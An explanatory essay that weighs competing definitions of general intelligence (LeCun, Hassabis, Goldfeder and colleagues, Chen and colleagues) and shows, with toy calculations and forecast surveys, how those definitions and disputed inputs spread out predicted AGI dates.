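Yann LeCun sees Moravec's paradox as evidence that people do not have general intelligence. If people find walking easy and algebra hard because evolution prepared them only for walking, their intelligence is specialised, and a machine that matched it would be specialised too. He made this case in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on December 15, 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion".

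Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Elon Musk posted "Demis is right". LeCun then answered both in the 2026 paper he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv.

### The argument from chess

Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, from planning to fine handiwork. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, such as medicine or plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because both rely on a definition of generality based on what people can do.

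Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun says this is because the brain has too little memory to search through many lines of play.

Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This seems the better argument, since generality concerns how many kinds of problem someone can handle, and losing at one doesn't change that. But large teams of specialists designed the 747 using knowledge built up over generations, so it is better evidence of what humanity can do collectively than of what any one brain can do.

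In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran treats generality as a comparison. He considers people more general than calculators and probably most plants, but thinks some animals and AI systems are too different from people for either side to count as "more general". If he is right, LeCun can deny that people are general in an absolute sense, and Hassabis can still call them far more general than a chess program.

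### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible, citing a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. It concerns methods that search for the best of many options by testing them one at a time. Averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options, all such methods do equally well. A related theorem covers prediction, and a small example shows why it holds.

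Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a learner sees it for three days and has to predict the fourth. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible four-day records. One method predicts that the lamp will stay as it was on day three, and another predicts that it will change. For each record in which the first method is right, there is another with the same first three days in which the second is right. Both are therefore right in 8 of the 16 records, and so is any other method.

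If lamps change at most once in four days, only eight records are left. The first method is right in six of them and the second in two.

The real world is more like the second case. Objects usually stay where they are, and similar causes usually have similar effects. A learner that relies on such regularities can do well at an enormous range of the problems that occur, and its failures on the rest hardly matter. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that matches people at everything people do.

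Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem mainly against definitions that cover anything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's. It doesn't strictly apply even to Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives simple environments more weight, because the theorem counts all problems equally. Easwaran raises a more relevant objection to their measure. He notes that their ideal agent is best only if we accept their particular weights, and he sees little reason to think any one set is correct.

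Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true even for a grid of just 50 black or white cells, which can show 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, different pictures. Storing an arbitrary rule that sorts these pictures into two groups takes one bit per picture. By Erdil's figure of 100 terabytes, the brain holds 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is too few for almost all of these rules. But almost all of the rules are patternless lists that nobody needs to learn, and a computer with the same memory could not store them either.

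### Specialists and trade-offs

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a practical argument that does not depend on the theorem. A system with limited resources has fewer resources for each task when it takes on more tasks, so they expect one AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do each task worse than a specialist would. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program. They allow an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself.

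Recent evidence on this is mixed. A small model trained on several fields at once scored about three points lower in maths than when trained on maths alone. But in the RoboColosseum tests, the general models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better than models built to control robots. When tasks have a lot in common, effort on one also helps with others, so a generalist may lose little or even gain.

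Alison Gopnik also relies on trade-offs when she denies that general intelligence exists, such as the one between quick learning and long-term planning in young children. According to Scientific American, she expects similar limits in machines and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". A child faces this trade-off because they have only one brain, but a developer can let one copy of a model keep learning while an unchanged copy carries out a long plan. Such trade-offs might make AI more expensive without limiting what a group of models can do together.

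### What unlimited time and memory would allow

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he claims that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He compares such a system to a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. He describes both the human brain and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as approximate Turing machines.

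A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program. Suppose a chess program performs 100 billion operations to choose a move. A person doing one operation a second would need about 3,200 years to arrive at the same move, so we would not call that person a strong chess player.

The person would not have learned chess either, since somebody else wrote the instructions. Easwaran makes a similar point about Turing's universal machine, which can imitate another machine only after someone supplies a description of that machine. He suggests the intelligence may be in the description. The ability to compute anything is therefore weaker than the ability to learn anything, which Hassabis's argument requires.

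His standard is also too broad. With enough memory, even a home computer from the 1980s can carry out any computation. If being an approximate Turing machine were enough for AGI, today's models would already qualify by his own description. Yet in January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that they were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026), so he must think it requires something more.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, but say that even if it were, this would make no difference, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. They are right that these limits matter. A forecaster needs to know how much a person can learn in a lifetime, and neither side's mathematics establishes this.

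### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions by whether a system has to do tasks or learn them, and by scope. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. They reject all the leading definitions.

| Definition | What it asks for | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Impossible with finite resources |
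| Morris and colleagues | Human level or better on a wide range of tasks | Impossible with finite resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult's thinking | Inconsistent, because people are not general |
| Hassabis | Pretty much any cognitive task people can do | Inconsistent, because it covers only people's tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet | Acquiring skills efficiently | Inconsistent, because he admits people are general only "in a limited sense" |
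| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent, because it covers only some tasks, and hard to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The objection to Morris and colleagues seems wrong. Skilled people already do these tasks at human level with finite brains, and a developer could in principle combine as many specialised parts as the tasks require. Most of the other objections concern the word "general", so a forecaster could call the target "human-level AI" and keep the same date. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define a field's goal, because researchers who think people are general may aim only to imitate them. This is a reason to choose a different research goal, but it does not make human-level AI harder to reach.

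Their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people cannot. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they don't call SAI general, and they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against people. LeCun has also said that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder.

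Goldfeder and colleagues do not define usefulness or say how fast a system has to adapt. Their formal definition requires the system to beat people at any human task, which would include plumbing, but in their abstract they write "anything important". They also object to human benchmarks, but a tester would still need to know how well people do to tell whether a system exceeds them.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

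In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. They begin by assuming that people have it. They call the view that people don't "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do.

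Chen and his co-authors judge the evidence in three tiers, Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university. The first is basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73 percent of the time. The second tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors think leading models meet the first two, and they don't require the third because few people meet it.

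They also reject the learning-efficiency view, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. The argument holds for chess, where the rules stay the same, but is less convincing for a job that changes every year.

Some critics dispute how Chen and his co-authors define AGI. Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, points out that they define it by what people can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to expect a machine to move. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The distinction matters for timelines because a system could have some general intelligence and still be unable to do much of what people do.

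Others dispute the evidence from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks a person's good answers are evidence of intelligence partly because we know that a human brain produced them. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that training to predict text is enough to explain what language models do, so we need not credit them with intelligence. He would accept AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since its mechanism would produce everything it did.

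*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that AGI originally meant reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks do not establish. It describes a study in which models often rated news sources much as people did, but gave confident ratings where people held back because the evidence was thin. The paper's complaint that models struggle with long tasks now looks weak for software, but its complaint about reliability still applies. The best model completed only about a fifth of the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

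### What happens to the date

If general intelligence does not exist, nobody can forecast when machines will have it. But LeCun still forecasts human-level AI in the mid-2030s or somewhat earlier, and calls people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". Someone who agrees with him or Gopnik can forecast each human ability separately, as in the skill-bundle view.

If Chen and his co-authors are right, AGI had already arrived by early 2026. Their standard does not require perfect reliability, fast learning or a body, so an employer would still not know when AI could take over a particular job. Forecasters would need another name for that later point. Shane Legg already separates the two milestones to some extent. He expects a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, perhaps as early as 2028.

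The forecast date for SAI depends on how quickly developers must be able to bring an AI system above human level in a new occupation. Suppose this now takes a year, and the time needed halves every year. It would fall to a month after 3.6 years and to a day after 8.5 years. These figures are invented, and they apply only if the time falls at the same rate for every occupation. If plumbing took twice as long as accountancy and the time fell at the same rate for both, SAI would arrive a year later than a forecast based on accountancy would predict.

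## How far apart are the dates when the same evidence is read in each way?

Forecasters with different conceptions of intelligence usually also rely on different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their dates comes from the conceptions. In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published a model that avoids part of this problem by using a single collection of benchmark scores. The Lab estimated four separate abilities from those scores and projected when AI would match people at three of them.

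### Four abilities from one set of scores

The Lab tried to place people on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates each AI model with a single number. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC grid puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single number per test-taker cannot reproduce both results.

In the new version, every test-taker has four abilities, A₁ to A₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and four weights, w₁ to w₄, which determine how much each ability counts. If we ignore marks gained by guessing, then

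expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(D − w₁A₁ − w₂A₂ − w₃A₃ − w₄A₄))

The Lab also included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts in a field. The calculation uses their scores to estimate the human level, which anyone who forecasts with the ECI has to guess.

The Lab named each ability for the benchmarks that depend on it most, rather than choosing the abilities beforehand. It used "fluid intelligence" for the ability behind abstract puzzles, and "agentic capabilities" (working through long tasks without help) for the one behind repairs to real software. The Lab made no forecast for one ability, because it is measured mostly by old question-answering tests that no leading recent model has taken. For the other three, the Lab extended the recent trend of the best models.

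| Ability | Best models at the end of August 2026 | When the trend passes stronger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every group | Already has |
| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people, below experts | Experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |

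On the learning-efficiency view, fluid intelligence would matter most, because the puzzles used to measure it need little prior knowledge. On the skill-bundle view, if AI must equal top performers at everything, the date depends on the slowest ability and is mid-2028 at the earliest. The data gives no date for the embodied view, since none of the abilities involves a body. The dates it does give are only about two years apart.

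Even those dates are uncertain, because the Lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities until the Lab added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and it favored results in which each new model in a family was better than the one before. The runs then produced consistent abilities, but four of the ten still placed the groups of people differently. In those four, the best models remain below average people in fluid intelligence but will soon pass every group in agentic capabilities. Both versions fit the scores equally well.

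The science result also means less than it seems to. On one chemistry test, experts in the field scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent, but the test mostly measures recall. Every model since 2023 that the Lab placed on this scale ranks above all nine groups, yet few people would say the 2023 models were better at science than scientists.

The formula adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. This suits people who judge a model by the average of its skills better than people who judge it by its weakest skill. The Lab tried a version in which doing well on a benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

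The four-ability model still predicted the Lab's held-out scores far better than a one-ability version did. This counts against a strict single-factor view, at least when the test-takers include people. It is weaker evidence about AI models alone, for which several other studies found one dominant factor. The Lab finished its work before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose results on the ARC-AGI-3 games might have moved the dates for fluid intelligence forward.

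### Which results count as progress

The Lab's dates are close together partly because they all assume that a higher benchmark score is progress. People with different views of intelligence often disagree about whether it is. The table shows how people with each view would read five results from 2026.

| Result | Single-factor | Skill-bundle | Learning-efficiency | Embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
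| GPT-6 Astra reaches 167 on the ECI, up from 150 for GPT-5 | Yes. The underlying ability rose | Partly. The average rose, but some skills may not have improved | Only if the gain did not come from extra practice | No. It says nothing about physical work |
| Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon reaches 16 hours or more | Yes. Longer tasks need more of the same ability | Yes, for software. Other skills need their own tests | Hardly. Developers train models heavily on software | No. The tasks are all done on a computer |
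| GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, where the best model in March scored 0.5% | Yes. A strong model should cope with unfamiliar tasks | Yes, but only for the skills the games need | Yes, unless it had practised on similar games | Hardly. The games have fixed rules and no objects to handle |
| Training on office work improves a model's programming | Yes. One ability serves both | Yes, if checking one's work is on the list of skills | No. The model gained skills, but nobody showed that it learns faster | No. Both are desk work |
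| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robots better than models built for it | Yes. Ability from other work carried over | Partly. The robots still fail most unfamiliar tasks | Unclear. Outsiders don't know how much the models had practised | Yes. The robots got further with real objects |

All five results count as progress on the single-factor view, but only the robot result clearly does on the embodied view, and even it doesn't fit easily with a strict version of that view.

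We can work out roughly what such disagreements do to a date. Suppose a forecaster accepts only part of the ECI's rise as progress and puts the rest down to practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks. Count from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that Epoch AI fixed at 130. The index has since risen 37 points, to 167 in September 2026, and now gains about 15 points a year. If the human mark is 210, and c is the share of the rise she accepts, then

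years left = (80 − 37c) ÷ 15c

| Share accepted | Present value | Yearly gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 167 | 15 | July 2029 |
| Half | 148.5 | 7.5 | Late 2034 |
| One fifth | 137.4 | 3 | Late 2050 |

Accepting half of the rise instead of all of it nearly triples the wait, because it both increases the distance left and slows the rate. Someone who accepts none of it gets no date, however high the index climbs. The mark of 210 and the shares are invented, and nobody has measured the true share. But the calculation shows how two people can look at the same graph and give dates twenty years apart without either making an arithmetic mistake.

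### What the published forecasts ask for

Published dates also differ because forecasters predict different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. The AI Futures Project published its newest dates in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

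| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A "superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | "Top-expert-dominating AI": better than top experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
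| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI as the Institute defines it | Median 2047 |
| Experts | AGI as the Institute defines it | Median 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the criteria for the later one include a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, while those for the earlier one require no physical work.

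The Institute's definition also requires an AI system to outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be for sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent, and it does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

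Depending on one's view of intelligence, the word "every" in a definition of AGI may delay the date more than the 90th percentile does. Suppose there are 500 occupations and AI reaches the required level in an average one in 2035. If the dates for individual occupations are independent and have a standard deviation of five years, the last will probably come about three standard deviations after the average, in 2050. If the standard deviation is only one year, the last comes in 2038. The strict definition hardly changes the date for someone who holds the single-factor view, because she expects abilities to rise together, but it could add fifteen years on the skill-bundle view.

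A forecaster can give different dates without changing their view of AI. On Epoch AI's podcast, Barnett put the abilities needed for explosive economic growth 10 to 15 years away. His median estimate for when growth would exceed 30 percent a year was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that such abilities would produce it.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score it. The report includes a yearly grading of its own predictions, which counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. "AGI 2027" would be a very bold prediction under the Institute's definition, but by the standards of the *Nature* article that found general intelligence in current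 models, it had already come true when Benaich wrote it.

### A gap that definitions do not explain

The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI resembles the Institute's AGI, since both definitions exclude physical work and require AI to do nearly everything else. The Project's standard is higher in one respect, because it compares AI with the top experts instead of the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and his colleagues give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which is more than twenty years earlier than the Institute's medians. The Institute's requirements on cost and on every occupation might explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it.

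A question about METR's time horizon suggests where much of the rest comes from, because METR's measure leaves less room for different definitions. The Institute asked when a model would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent success. The median expert said 2030. The best model at the start of the survey managed an hour and a half, so

doublings needed = log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) = 2.4

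and the expert's answer implies one doubling every 18 to 23 months. The recent trend had been about four months. The panel also predicted that the horizon would reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured a model in that range before the survey had even closed.

The experts' late date for AGI therefore reflects both a demanding definition and an expectation of slow progress. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power, but recent progress has been faster than they forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are weak evidence about who is right about 2050, since a forecaster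 can misjudge next year's software scores and still be right that other kinds of work will take decades.

### When people share a view and still disagree

Forecasters who largely agree about intelligence can still give dates years apart. Those at the AI Futures Project share a computer model in which capability is a single quantity that rises with computing power and better software. In the project's April 2026 update, Lifland's median for the automation of programming was mid-2030, two years after Kokotajlo's. Part of this gap came from the numbers they entered and part from intuition. The project calls the largest difference outside the model "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

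*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version that shows how much depends on the numbers. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months left = log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)] × doubling time

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, was 2 in August 2026 and would have to reach 20. He estimated that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, so this would take 21 months, until spring 2028. The date is autumn 2027 if the starting uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in an April survey, and spring 2030 if it is 1.04, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible value. So the date moves by two and a half years depending on how much faster programmers are working now, which has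 nothing to do with what intelligence is. That speedup is hard to measure, because programmers may overrate the help they get, and those who expect AI to be most useful were less willing to take part in METR's study.

The speed of AI research is another uncertain input. METR's estimate in November that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, with roughly 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI, implies that AI alone had raised the pace by

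0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or to about 1.7 times the old rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Nothing in METR's report required him to change his mind about what intelligence is.

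The estimate is very uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult it assumed the tests were. At 1.1, with the same 80 percent, AI would have raised the pace by only 8 percent, which would remove most of the reason for moving the date.

Lifland and colleagues got different dates from different methods, even when using METR's main figure. Their full model, restricted to runs that match that figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent growth in research taste (the ability to tell which experiments are worth running) gives July or September. A trend based on how much AI companies' staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz read the same report and put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

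Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much one person's date can move. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median date for AGI as 2027 in early 2024, 2028 in February 2025 and the end of 2029 in August 2025. By November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from AGI, but the changes in his dates mostly followed news about the pace of progress.

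Erdil and Barnett also gave estimates of the time until rapid growth that differed by about a factor of three, although they agreed that AI's main economic effect would come from doing ordinary work rather than the work of a few brilliant scientists, and that evolution had made handling objects hard to automate. A low opinion of language models does not always lead to a late date. LeCun expects human-level AI by the mid-2030s, ten to twenty years before the dates Erdil gave in 2025 for automating remote work, and Chollet had halved his own estimate by September 2026.

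Forecasters often look at different evidence. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone who saw only Anthropic's released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. METR's estimate rose to 1.9 when it included recent internal models. Naam, who thinks AI is far less capable at real research than the benchmarks suggest, relies on figures from OpenAI and Google and uses few from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published comparable ones. He and Lifland could both be right about the companies they studied.

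People who accepted METR's measurements disagreed about whether AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy. METR therefore surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters on what would follow from such automation, and described the survey in *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025).

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the Institute's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. This finding covers all kinds of questions about AI, not only AGI. If it also holds for AGI dates, about half of the spread would remain even if every expert adopted the same view of intelligence.

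Finally, some dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project forecasts progress as fast as is technically possible, and Lifland and his colleagues want the industry to pause. If companies or governments did pause, AGI could arrive years after 2027 and the technical forecast could still have been right.
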